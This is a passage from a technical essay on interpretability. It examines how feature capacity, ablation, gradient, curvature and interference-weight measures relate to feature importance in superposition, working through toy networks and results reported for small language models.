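$$C_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\sum_j (w_j\cdot w_i)^2},$$

where the sum runs over all features, including feature $i$ itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and a feature with no direction has a capacity of 0 by convention. In an antipodal pair of equal lengths, each feature has 1/2. Each of the three arrows in the plane has 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4), or 2/3, so together they use exactly the two dimensions available. The capacities in a layer can never add up to more than its number of dimensions.

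If the features are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, a feature's capacity $C_i$ is also the squared correlation between its true value and its linear readout.

### Equal marginal benefits

Suppose we could take a little capacity from one feature and give it to another, and that this reduced the total loss. The original division was then not the best one. At the optimum no such transfer helps, so every partly represented feature must gain equally from a little more capacity. Scherlis and colleagues write this condition as

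$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial C_i}\;\begin{cases}\le \mu & \text{if } C_i = 0\\ = \mu & \text{if } 0 < C_i < 1\\ \ge \mu & \text{if } C_i = 1,\end{cases}$$

where $\mu$ is the same for all features in the layer. For a feature with capacity 0, even the first small amount would reduce the loss too little to justify taking it from another feature. A feature with capacity 1 may be worth more than a whole dimension, but it has no use for more than one.

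Features with equal marginal benefits can differ in importance, because a more important feature receives more capacity until the benefit of adding a little more has fallen to $\mu$. Capacity is divided this way only if returns diminish. If each addition were worth more than the last, the best division would give every feature either a whole dimension or nothing. In the model that Scherlis and colleagues solve, returns diminish when features are sparse and increase when they are dense.

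The argument assumes that extra capacity never raises the loss, and that some arrangement of directions exists for every division of capacity.

### From capacity back to importance

Turning a capacity into an importance requires a formula for the loss. Scherlis and colleagues derive one for a small network that has to compute a weighted sum of squares:

$$y = \sum_i v_i x_i^2, \qquad \tilde y = \Big\|\sum_i x_i w_i\Big\|^2 + b .$$

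Here $y$ is the target, $\tilde y$ is the network's output, and the coefficient $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The feature values $x_i$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Their *kurtosis* $k$, the average of $x_i^4$, is higher for sparser features. If a feature is present with probability $p$ and its values when present are uniformly distributed on an interval centered at zero, then $k = 9/(5p)$.

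Let $n_i$ be the squared length of $w_i$. With the best bias, the expected squared error is

$$L = (k-1)\sum_i (n_i - v_i)^2 + 2\sum_{i\neq j}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2 .$$

The second sum is the interference. By the definition of capacity, the squared overlaps of feature $i$ with all features, including itself, add up to $n_i^2/C_i$. The marginal benefit of capacity is therefore $2n_i^2/C_i^2$. If this is equal for all partly represented features, so is the ratio $n_i/C_i$, which we can call $\lambda$. Choosing the best lengths as well gives

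$$C_i = \frac{k-1}{k-3}\cdot\frac{v_i}{\lambda} - \frac{2}{k-3},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. Solving for the importance gives

$$\frac{v_i}{\lambda} = \frac{(k-3)\,C_i + 2}{k-1}, \qquad k > 3 .$$

For $k = 11$ and a capacity of 0.5, the right-hand side is (8 × 0.5 + 2)/10, or 0.6. The feature has 60% of the importance it would need for a dimension of its own. At a kurtosis of 3 or below, the best solution has no superposition, and the formula does not apply.

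Scherlis and colleagues give all features the same kurtosis, but the derivation also works if each has its own. The importance that corresponds to a given capacity then depends on how often the feature is present:

| Capacity | $v/\lambda$ if present on 36% of inputs ($k=5$) | On 16% ($k=11$) | On 1.8% ($k=101$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | at most 0.50 | at most 0.20 | at most 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
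| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 1 | at least 1 | at least 1 | at least 1 |

Suppose a network with two dimensions has three features of importance 1, 0.8 and 0.6, all with a kurtosis of 11. Their best capacities are 0.896, 0.667 and 0.438. The formula turns these into 0.917, 0.733 and 0.55, which are in the correct ratio, 1 to 0.8 to 0.6. The capacities are in the ratio 1 to 0.74 to 0.49, so treating capacity as importance would understate the importance of the two weaker features.

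If we add a fourth feature of importance 0.1, it gets no capacity. From this we could conclude only that its importance is at most $0.2\lambda$, or about 0.22. A feature with capacity 1 could have an importance of $\lambda$ or of $100\lambda$, so capacity gives only a lower bound on the importance of the features that matter most.

In this model, the missing information can be read from the lengths of the directions, because a fully represented feature has a direction whose length equals its importance, $n_i = v_i$. This works only because the importance is part of the target. In the original toy model of Elhage and colleagues, a feature with its own dimension has length 1 whatever its importance weight. That weight is also on a different scale from $v_i$. Ignoring a feature in the present model adds $(k-1)v_i^2$ to the loss, so a feature with 0.6 times the importance of another adds only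 0.36 times as much.

### When capacity does not follow importance

Scherlis and colleagues found that a sparse feature's capacity rose smoothly from 0 to 1 in their network as its importance increased, but stayed near 1/2 over a wide range of importance in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. They attribute this plateau to antipodal pairs, in which two features lie on the same line and point in opposite directions. The two features can have unequal capacities only if their directions have unequal lengths, but each direction needs a length close to 1 for the model to reconstruct its feature at the right size.

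In the two-feature network at $p = 0.1$, both capacities are 1/2 for every importance weight from 0.057 to 17.5, so they determine the weight only to within a factor of about 300. Even the lower bound for a full dimension does not hold in general. With six features in three dimensions, Scherlis and colleagues found features in superposition that were orders of magnitude more important than any other.

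Features of equal importance can also have different capacities. In the narrow networks that Guo and colleagues trained, the formula would give the dropped features lower importance than the represented ones, although all the features were identical. When they varied the firing probabilities but kept the importance weights equal, they calculated that more frequent features take up more of the layer.

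The number of features a network keeps also depends on the settings of the training algorithm. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore trained toy networks on the same data, with equal importance weights for the features but different amounts of *weight decay*, which shrinks the weights at every step. With strong decay, the networks represented roughly as many features as they had dimensions. With a negative setting, which pushes every direction towards length 1, they represented nearly all the features.

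### What the method needs in a language model

To apply the formula to a language model, we would need the directions of its features, a formula for how its loss depends on the features' capacities, and some assurance that training had divided capacity optimally. We don't have the first two.

Computing capacity requires a complete list of features, because a feature's overlap with every other feature enters the denominator. If a dictionary represents one feature with three nearly parallel latents, each has a capacity of at most about 1/3. If the dictionary misses features, the capacities of the others will be too high. Latents also differ between training runs, so their capacities may differ too.

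*Superposition as Lossy Compression* avoids this problem by measuring each latent's share of the total activation:

$$q_i = \frac{\sum_s |z_{i,s}|}{\sum_j\sum_s |z_{j,s}|},$$

where $z_{i,s}$ is the value of latent $i$ on sample $s$. The paper treats this as the latent's share of the network's representational budget. It argues that the shares reflect importance because the sparsity penalty forces each latent to justify its size by improving the reconstruction. But this refers to the reconstruction of the activations, not to the network's loss. A latent that is active on half of all tokens has 50 times the share of one that is active on 1% with the same value, even if neither affects the predictions. In toy models, a measure of superposition computed from all the shares together had a correlation of 0.94 with the true amount. This supports using the shares to estimate how many features a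 layer holds, but it doesn't validate any single share as an importance.

There is no known formula for how a language model's loss depends on the capacity of each feature. The curvature weights could describe the effect of small errors, but computing them also requires the directions.

The assumption that capacity is divided optimally is less of a problem. For partly represented features, the argument compares only small transfers of capacity, so it should also hold at a local minimum. But a local minimum can leave out a feature that would have been worth representing, so the upper bound at capacity 0 is unreliable.

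### Importance curves from models of several sizes

Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022 comparing the losses of models of different sizes, which doesn't require knowing the features' directions. In the linear toy network, the successive drops in loss as models grow trace the importance curve. Whether this holds in language models depends on how much they rely on superposition.

Liu and colleagues tested how the loss depends on width in toy networks with 10,240 features and equal importance weights. They made the firing probability fall with rank exponentially, as a power law or linearly. When superposition was weak, the loss was close to the total firing probability of the features the network dropped, multiplied by their mean square value when present, so the shape of the loss curve differed among the three cases. If the firing probability of feature $i$ falls as $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$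 above 1, the loss in a network of width $m$ falls roughly as $m^{-(\alpha-1)}$, so one can estimate $\alpha$ from the loss curve.

When superposition was strong, the loss was roughly proportional to $1/m$ for all three sets of frequencies. This is because when many directions are spread fairly evenly through $m$ dimensions, the squared overlap between two of them averages about $1/m$. Doubling the width therefore halves the loss from interference, almost regardless of how often each feature occurs. The exponent depended on the frequencies again only when they fell very steeply, with $\alpha$ above about 1.5. As long as the overlaps stay near this average, even very different importance weights should change only the height of the loss curve, not its $1/m$ decline.

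Liu and colleagues argue that language models are in this regime. They examined four families of models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, treating each token in the vocabulary as a feature and taking its direction from the matrix that computes the logits. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as $1/m$, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as $m^{-0.91 \pm 0.04}$.

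This agreement is suggestive, but Shi and colleagues point out that measurements of the final matrix do not show what causes the loss to fall throughout the network. The models also get deeper as they get wider. Liu and colleagues obtained an exponent of 0.88 for another family, Chinchilla, by multiplying the published exponent for parameter count, 0.35, by 2.52, because parameter count grew as width to the power 2.52. Such a figure can't separate the effect of width from that of depth.

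*On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition* (Katta, 2024) raises a related difficulty. Earlier experiments found that a model's loss depends mainly on its number of parameters and hardly at all on its shape. Doubling a model's width and using a quarter as many layers keeps the number of parameters about the same but halves the number of neurons. Katta assumes that two models with equal loss have learned the same features, so the wider model must store twice as many features per neuron. But the number of features a neuron can support depends on their sparsity, which is a property of the data and is the same for both models. Katta concludes that either superposition is not a complete account of how models represent features, or models with equal loss do not learn the same features.

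This conclusion does not follow if the narrower model stores fewer features per neuron than it could. Katta's limit comes from the mathematics of recovering sparse signals and is a maximum that neither model has to reach. The calculation also assigns each feature to a single layer, although a feature may persist through many. But the observation about shape is a problem for the importance curve, because if models of very different widths can have the same loss, we can't interpret the loss as a function of how many dimensions a layer has for its features.

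Guo and colleagues suggest a more modest use of these curves, which is to estimate statistics of the whole feature set, such as the number of features in natural language. In their toy networks, the loss begins to fall as $1/m$ once the width $m$ exceeds a critical value proportional to $\bar E\ln(n/\bar E)$, where $n$ is the number of features and $\bar E$ is the average number active at a time. The critical width and the loss could then be used to estimate these overall statistics, but not the importance of any individual feature.

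### Frequency in place of importance

A different explanation of scaling leaves out overlapping directions altogether. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that a model learns separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call *quanta*, in order of usefulness. Each prediction depends on at most one quantum, and learning any quantum lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it applies. The most useful quanta are then simply the most frequent. If quantum $r$ applies on a fraction of predictions proportional to $r^{-(\alpha+1)}$, the loss still to be removed after learning $n$ of them is

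$$L_n - L_\infty \;\propto\; \sum_{r>n} r^{-(\alpha+1)} \;\approx\; \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

Michaud and colleagues also assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, so as the model grows, the loss falls with the same exponent $\alpha$.

For six models in the Pythia family, they measured an exponent of 0.083, excluding a seventh, larger model that did not fit the trend. This implies that the frequencies of the quanta should fall with rank as a power of −1.083. To check, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped them by the similarity of their gradients, assuming that similar gradients indicate the same skill. The sizes of the groups fell with rank as a power of about −1.24.

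Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty of this slope at 0.2 or more, so it is compatible with the prediction but also with very different ones. Halving the loss takes about 4,200 times as many parameters if the exponent is 0.083, but 18 times as many if it is 0.24, the exponent that the measured slope implies. On an artificial task where the true slope was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1. Michaud and colleagues also found that predictions of most tokens improve at several model sizes, which suggests that these predictions depend on more than one quantum.

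The assumption of equal gains is what allows frequency to replace importance, and a loss curve cannot test it. In this kind of model, a quantum or feature contributes its frequency multiplied by its gain, the reduction in loss each time it applies. Three sets of features can have the same contributions for different reasons:

| Feature | Set 1: frequency × gain | Set 2: frequency × gain | Set 3: frequency × gain | Contribution to the average loss (nats) |
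|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% × 0.4 | 5% × 0.8 | 1% × 4 | 0.04 |
| B | 5% × 0.4 | 5% × 0.4 | 5% × 0.4 | 0.02 |
| C | 2.5% × 0.4 | 5% × 0.2 | 25% × 0.04 | 0.01 |

A model that learned A, then B, then C would have the same sequence of losses in all three sets. In the first set the features differ only in frequency, in the second they differ only in gain, and in the third the most useful feature is the rarest. Michaud and colleagues make a similar point in an appendix, where they give rarer quanta larger gains and still get a curve close to a power law. If features also differ in how many parameters they need, the best order for learning them depends on how much each contributes per parameter, and a steep part of the curve could reflect features that need few parameters.

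Superposition treats frequency and importance differently, so a loss curve might in principle reflect both. But the curve gives only one number for each model size, while every feature has an unknown importance and an unknown frequency. The 2022 proposal therefore also included measuring how sparsely the neurons fire. In superposition, though, a neuron can respond to several features, so its firing rate is not the frequency of any one of them. For example, a neuron that responds to ten independent features, each present on 1% of inputs, fires on about 9.6% of inputs.

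The inference also depends on which theory of learning one assumes. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) points out that if frequency falls as one over rank, the quantization model predicts no power-law improvement from adding parameters, which contradicts observation. A different model of learning gives more realistic exponents with the same frequencies. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) attributes the smooth fall in loss during training to the number of tokens the model learns at each stage. This number again measures how many predictions improve, but not how much each feature contributes to them.

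A theory can match a scaling exponent without estimating the importance of any feature. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts how the loss falls with the amount of training data from two properties of the text: how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer, and how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance. The predictions agreed well with experiments on two datasets, though they concern data rather than model size.

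To learn which feature has which importance, we would have to match features across models of different sizes, since even a correct importance curve would not show this. *what makes larger models better* (2025), a set of notes from a talk, describes a small attempt with four eight-layer models of widths from 128 to 768. It defines a latent's importance as its largest activation over a dataset, and reports correlations of about 0.7 between this number and how closely the latent's activity matches that of a latent in a model of another width. This definition does not involve the loss, and strongly active latents may recur only because they are easier for a dictionary to find. The notes also report that wider models store more features and reach a lower loss with the same number of features, but do not establish how much each effect contributes.

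## Each measure tried on a network with known weights

In the two-feature toy network, the experimenter chooses the importance weights, so we can compute each measure exactly and compare it with those weights. For a language model, we have no correct answer to check the measures against.

Let feature 1 have weight 1 and feature 2 weight 0.5, and let each fire with probability 0.1. Storing both features is then the best of the three candidate solutions. With directions [1, −1] and zero biases, the single activation is $x = f_1 - f_2$, and the loss on one input is

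$$(f_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x))^2 + 0.5\,(f_2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x))^2 .$$

Each feature is present alone on 9% of inputs, where the network restores it exactly. When both are present, on 1% of inputs, each output is too low by the smaller of the two values. The average loss is 0.0025.

This idealised solution is not exactly optimal. Making feature 1's direction about 1% longer and adding tiny positive biases would lower the loss by less than 1%.

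Only the ratio of the weights affects the best solution, so a measure succeeds if its value for feature 2 is half its value for feature 1.

### Removing each feature

If we delete feature 1's contribution, the activation becomes $-f_2$. Output 2 is now always right and output 1 is always zero, so the loss is the mean square of feature 1, which is $p/3$, or 0.0333. Deleting feature 2 instead gives half of that, 0.0167. The ablation effects are the increases over the original loss:

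$$A_1 = 0.0333 - 0.0025 = 0.0308, \qquad A_2 = 0.0167 - 0.0025 = 0.0142 .$$

To put these on the scale of the weights, we divide by the mean square $p/3$ and get 0.925 and 0.425. In general,

$$\frac{A_i}{p/3} = I_i - \frac{p\,(I_1+I_2)}{2} .$$

The subtracted term, here 0.075, is the interference between the two features, which disappears when either one is removed. It is the same for both features, so it removes a larger share of the smaller weight. When feature 2's weight is barely large enough for the network to store it, the interference cancels nearly all of that weight. For example, at a weight of 0.058, feature 2's rescaled ablation effect is only 0.005.

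Replacing a feature with its mean, 0.05, instead of zero hardly changes the ratio. Resampling gives effects of 0.0578 and 0.0289, exactly two to one. A resampled feature 1 interferes with feature 2 as often and as strongly as the real one, so the average error on feature 2 stays the same. The whole increase in loss comes from feature 1's output, where feature 1's weight multiplies it. This holds only if the features occur independently, and the ratio is exact only if they also have the same distribution.

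These calculations use the true feature values, which a researcher would have to estimate. An ideal SAE for this network has one latent that is active when $x$ is positive and another for when $x$ is negative. When both features are present, only the latent for the larger one is active, and its value is the difference between them. Deleting a latent changes only its own output, and the effects are 0.0317 and 0.0158, again exactly two to one. The latents are imperfect estimates of the features, but here they happen to give a better ratio than the true values do.

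### Gradients, curvature and masks

When a feature is alone, the network restores it perfectly, so the loss is at its minimum and the gradient is zero. Only the 1% of inputs with both features contribute to the first-order estimate. Removing feature 2 raises $x$ by $f_2$. If feature 1 is the larger, the slope of the loss is $-2f_2$ and the estimate is $-2f_2^2$. If feature 2 is the larger, the slope is $f_1$ and the estimate is $f_1f_2$. Averaging gives

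$$\hat A_2 = 0.01\left(-\tfrac16 + \tfrac18\right) = -0.0004 .$$

According to this estimate, removing feature 2 would lower the loss slightly, but removing it actually raises the loss by 0.0142. For feature 1, the estimate of 0.0017 has the right sign but is only about a twentieth of the true effect. Taking absolute values on each input before averaging gives 0.0033 and 0.0029, which both have the right sign but make the two features look almost equally important.

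The curvature term does much better. Half the second derivative of the loss is 1 when $x$ is positive and 0.5 when it is negative. This is a feature's own weight when it is present alone, and the weight of whichever feature has the larger value when both are present. Multiplying by the squared feature value and averaging gives 0.0329 and 0.0171, or 0.9875 and 0.5125 after dividing by $p/3$. Interference pulls the two estimates slightly towards each other, because the smaller feature is assigned the larger one's weight when both are present. The estimates are accurate partly because the toy loss is exactly quadratic on either side of zero.

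The second-order estimate of the effect of removal adds the first-order and curvature terms, giving 0.0346 for feature 1 and 0.0167 for feature 2. These are 12% and 18% too high because the quadratic treats the outputs as though they could fall below zero. Zhang and Wang flag a feature when the size of the curvature term relative to the first-order estimate exceeds 0.3. Computed from the averages, this ratio is about 20 for feature 1 and 41 for feature 2, so both would be flagged.

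Integrated gradients exactly reproduce the ablation effects if each feature has its own path. If one path removes both features together, the attributions are 0.0327 and 0.0148. For Matryoshka attribution, the only possible budget is one component. With zero as the replacement value, the weighted loss is lowest when the masks are 0.72 for feature 1 and 0.28 for feature 2.

| Measure | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 2 ÷ feature 1 |
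|---|---|---|---|
| **Importance weight** | **1** | **0.5** | **0.50** |
| Ablation effect, replacement by zero | 0.0308 | 0.0142 | 0.46 |
| The same, divided by the mean square | 0.925 | 0.425 | 0.46 |
| Ablation effect, replacement by the mean | 0.0287 | 0.0133 | 0.46 |
| Ablation effect, resampled value | 0.0578 | 0.0289 | 0.50 |
| Removal of an ideal SAE latent | 0.0317 | 0.0158 | 0.50 |
| First-order estimate | 0.0017 | −0.0004 | −0.25 |
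| First-order estimate, absolute values | 0.0033 | 0.0029 | 0.88 |
| Curvature term | 0.0329 | 0.0171 | 0.52 |
| The same, divided by the mean square | 0.9875 | 0.5125 | 0.52 |
| First-order and curvature terms together | 0.0346 | 0.0167 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients, separate paths | 0.0308 | 0.0142 | 0.46 |
| Integrated gradients, one shared path | 0.0327 | 0.0148 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka attribution, best masks | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
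| Capacity | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Firing probability | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

The last two measures cannot distinguish the features, because the network stores both the same way and they occur equally often. Causal importance cannot distinguish them either.

### Unequal frequencies and sizes

The raw effects rank the features correctly here only because both features have the same distribution. If both weights were 1, but feature 1 fired with probability 0.1 and feature 2 with probability 0.01, the ablation effects would be 0.033 and 0.003. They would differ by a factor of eleven although the features are equally important. Dividing each effect by its feature's mean square gives 0.99 and 0.90.

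The remaining difference comes from interference. Feature 1 is present in a tenth of the inputs where feature 2 appears, while feature 2 is present in a hundredth of those where feature 1 appears. Resampling doesn't remove the difference either, since dividing its effects by the mean squared change in each feature gives 0.99 for feature 1 and 0.94 for feature 2. Dividing the curvature term by each feature's mean square gives exactly 1 for both, because the two weights are equal and mixing one with the other doesn't change the result.

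The size of a feature's values matters even more than its frequency, because the loss squares those values. If both features have weight 1 and fire with probability 0.1, but feature 2's values run from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, the ablation effects are 0.028 and 0.128. A researcher with only these two numbers couldn't tell whether the features differ in importance, frequency or size. Dividing each effect by the feature's mean square separates importance from frequency and size, but the result, like the curvature weight, depends on how one scales each feature.

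### A feature that the network dropped

If both features fire half the time, with weights of 1 and 0.5 as before, storing both would give a loss of 0.0625. Dropping feature 2 and outputting its mean, 0.25, gives a loss of 0.0521, so the network drops feature 2.

Feature 2 now has no direction, so every measurement that starts from its direction returns zero. Deleting it changes nothing, the gradient and curvature along it are zero, and its capacity is zero. These results would be the same if its weight were 0.1 or 0.6. Feature 1, which is free of interference, has a rescaled ablation effect of exactly 1.

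The zeros correctly measure what feature 2 contributes to the trained network, but not how important the feature is, because its absence accounts for all of the network's remaining loss.

In a language model, a feature can also be lost at the next stage, when a dictionary fails to find it. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates artificial activations in which the experimenter sets each feature's frequency and size. It notes that SAEs have difficulty learning very rare features, while very frequent ones dominate the reconstruction loss. A rare feature could therefore be well represented in the network, and important to it, yet have no latent to measure.

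A good reconstruction doesn't rule this out. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained four kinds of SAE on artificial activations with 100 dimensions and 3,200 known features, about 20 of them present at a time. The SAEs had the right number of latents and the right sparsity. Three of the four kinds explained 67 to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. The fourth, which keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input, recovered nearly all of them in one version of the data. Ablating a latent from one of the other three would probably have measured the effect of a direction that wasn't a true feature.

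### Interference weights

Interference affects the connections between features as well as the features themselves. The two-feature network has four connections from inputs to outputs, which we can write as the matrix

$$U = W^{\top}W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The task needs only the two connections on the diagonal of $U$, which run from each feature to its own output. The other two are interference weights, which exist only because the features share a dimension. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call all the entries of $U$ *virtual weights* in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, because they are products of the network's matrices and are not stored separately.

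All four virtual weights here have the same size, so size can't tell us which ones the task needs. The change in loss can. If we could delete one connection at a time, we would find:

| Connection deleted | Change in loss |
|---|---|
| Feature 1 to output 1 | +0.0317 |
| Feature 2 to output 2 | +0.0158 |
| Feature 2 to output 1 | −0.0017 |
| Feature 1 to output 2 | −0.0008 |

The effects of the two needed connections have a ratio of exactly two to one, the same as the importance weights. Deleting a whole feature removes both a needed connection, which helps the network, and an interference weight, which harms it, so the feature's ablation effect did not reflect its importance weight.

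Olah and colleagues give two definitions of interference. One compares the observed weight with the ideal weight it would have without superposition. The other uses the change in loss, as in the table. Both require too much computation to apply to every virtual weight in a large model, because the number of virtual weights grows as the square of the number of features.

Their first toy model stores 100 features in 20 dimensions, each present in 2% of inputs. They trained it twice from different random starts. The needed connections were strongly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. The interference weights in this model were mostly small, so a size threshold would have removed most of them. Separating the two kinds of connection by size is harder in real dictionaries. For a feature that responds to base64 text (a way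 of writing data as letters and digits), earlier work had found needed and interfering connections of similar size.

To reproduce this overlap, Olah and colleagues replaced the task of copying each feature with

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ax + v),$$

where $A$ is a known, mostly empty matrix and $v$ is −0.1 for every output. The network has to compute this in superposition, and the task needs only about 200 of its 16,384 virtual weights.

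They then tested four inexpensive ways of finding the needed connections, counting a connection as real if deleting it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. The first is the size of the virtual weight $U_{ij}$. The second is how often the input and output are active together. The other two are averages of the connection's contribution:

$$\mathrm{ERA}_{ij} = U_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}\big[x_j\,\mathbf 1(\hat y_i > 0)\big], \qquad \mathrm{TWERA}_{ij} = U_{ij}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[x_j\,\hat y_i]}{\mathbb{E}[\hat y_i]} .$$

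*Expected residual attribution* (ERA) counts an input only when the output is active, and the target-weighted version (TWERA) gives more weight to strong outputs. In the two-feature network, ERA is 0.048 for both needed connections and −0.0017 for both interference weights. ERA clearly separates the two kinds of connection, but it doesn't use the loss, so it doesn't show that one feature is twice as important as the other.

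In the larger toy model, the four methods scored better when Olah and colleagues measured how much of the total benefit to the loss the chosen connections provided, rather than how many of the real connections were among them. Under the first measure, missing a real connection that barely affects the loss lowers the score only slightly. Olah and colleagues describe all these results as preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in them.

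### Attribution methods on the same model

Arora and colleagues tested Matryoshka attribution on a replication of this toy model. They froze the matrix that compresses the inputs, because this reproduced the original behaviour most consistently. Both Matryoshka attribution and *expected gradients*, a version of integrated gradients that samples random points on the path, beat all four simpler methods.

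Expected gradients were best at finding the connections in the known matrix $A$. With Matryoshka attribution, some reduced networks had a lower loss than the full network. This is possible because some interference weights increase the loss. In the two-feature network, deleting both interference weights would reduce the loss from 0.0025 to zero.

These tests show that attribution can recover changes in loss, at least in a small network where each output has a known target. They don't test whether it can recover importance weights, because every output has the same importance weight in both versions of the toy model.

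### The same test in a small language model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They used a transcoder for its feed-forward layer and multiplied out all the connections between tokens, positions, latents and logits, which gave 331 million virtual weights. The correct circuit is unknown, so the change in loss has to serve as the standard.

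They measured each weight in two ways. Its *helpfulness* is its ablation effect. Its *effectiveness* is the curvature estimate of the KL divergence from deleting it. For a weight that adds an amount $a$ to the logit of token $j$, the change in loss on one prediction has an exact formula:

$$\Delta L = \ln\!\big(1 - P(j)(1-e^{-a})\big) + a\,\mathbf 1(j \text{ comes next}).$$

If $a$ is 1 and $P(j)$ is 0.2, deleting the weight raises the loss by 0.865 nats when token $j$ comes next and lowers it by 0.135 nats otherwise. A weight that promotes a token that never comes next can therefore only raise the loss. Turner and colleagues found that the largest direct connection from the token "IN" is such a weight. It promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, and its effectiveness was about a thousandth that of the most effective connections from "IN".

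Curvature is positive whether a weight helps or harms the network, so it can't distinguish the two. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful. But the most effective weights were all helpful, and the largest helpful effect in each group of connections was at least ten times the largest harmful one. A likely reason is that training corrects the most damaging connections first.

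Deleting the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and deleting 85% raised it by 0.07. Deleting the smallest weights first raised the loss far more. But even after removing the least effective weights, many important connections remained. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness, although 2.4% of the sample accounted for 90% of the total. Estimating these averages took a billion tokens, because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others.

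### Other networks with known answers

*InterpBench* (2024) trained transformers to implement known circuits, to test whether methods find the right components. The collection has since grown to 86 networks. In a test on 16 of them, attribution patching with integrated gradients was highly competitive with a slower method that intervenes on connections directly. The benchmark specifies which components belong to each circuit but not how much each one matters, so a method could score well without measuring importance accurately.

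*FlyHack* (2026) removes each connection in turn from models of a fly's visual system whose wiring follows the real connections between neurons. It compares the size of each effect with gradient estimates that use the same replacement value. The estimates still missed many important connections. Listing the 20 most important connections for each of 20 combinations of model and behaviour gives 400 entries. When the replacement was the mean, integrated gradients ranked 127 of these entries outside their own top 40, and first-order estimates ranked 72 outside theirs.

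A known answer for one network may not apply to another that does the same task. McCann used the effects of components in one small bracket-tracking network to predict those in networks trained from other random starts. Even after aligning the networks' internal parts, the effects correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69.

Methods that split a network's weights into simpler parts can be tested on toy models of superposition, where the correct parts are known. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) treats the weights belonging to each feature as one mechanism, and its method recovers these mechanisms with a small error. Bushnaq and colleagues report that this method worked only for a very narrow range of settings. Their stochastic version was less sensitive to the settings, and it also recovered the mechanisms after they added an extra matrix inside the toy network, which was very difficult with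 the older method.

Recovering a feature's direction is easier than separating needed connections from interference, which Shi and colleagues list as an open question for these methods. One obstacle is that these methods split the weights into a sum of parts, and Olah and colleagues describe a case where this is unnatural. Suppose a network has to double two features stored as opposite directions on one line. A single weight of 2 doubles both. If each feature had its own mechanism with a weight of 2, the weights would add up to 4.

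## Does the importance weight name anything in a real network?

Ablation and curvature came close to the right answer in the two-feature network, but there the experimenter had put importance weights into the loss. A language model's loss contains none, so the same measures might return numbers without estimating anything of the kind. The claim that a real network's features have importance weights rests on five premises:

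1. The network has a definite set of features.
2. Its loss is a sum with one term for each feature.
3. Each term is a squared error multiplied by a number.
4. The number is the same on every input.
5. The task determines the number, and the trained network does not.

As it turns out, some of these are easiest to defend by giving up another.

### A definite set of features

Elhage and colleagues give two reasons to think that features are more than a convenient way of dividing up activations. The same features, such as curve detectors in image classifiers, seem to form in different models. Some candidates also look more basic than others. "Cat" and "car" seem to be features, while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" seem to be mixtures. Their working definition of a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, and they admit that this is slightly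 circular.

Nobody has that imagined network to inspect, so most of the evidence comes from dictionaries, which can contain different features even when trained on the same data. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B. SAEs that differed only in their random initialization shared just 30% of their latents.

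The units also change with the size of the dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction, so they held information the smaller dictionary had missed, while others duplicated latents already there. The researchers also trained a second SAE on the directions of the first, and it split a latent for Einstein into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people.

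Their simplest illustration is a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary may use six latents, one for each colour and shape. A larger one can reduce the sparsity penalty by using nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". If we give each colour a weight of 1 and each shape a weight of 0.2, an error in the "blue square" latent is an equal error in both blue and square. All nine combined latents therefore have a weight of 1.2, which no longer distinguishes colours from shapes. The nine weights also overstate the loss from some mistakes. Taking a blue square for a blue circle gets two shapes wrong and should add 0.4 to the loss, but it puts an error of 1 into two combined latents, which adds 2.4.

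Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each from a different random start. About 52% of the latents reappeared in nearly every other SAE and about 10% in almost none. The latents that failed to reappear had little effect on the loss, and together they spanned much the same subspace in every run. An experiment on artificial data shows how this can happen even when the features are definite. Of 100 true features, 20 lay in a shared two-dimensional subspace. The SAEs found the other 80 almost every time, but a latent for one of those 20 had only about a one in four chance of reappearing in another run.

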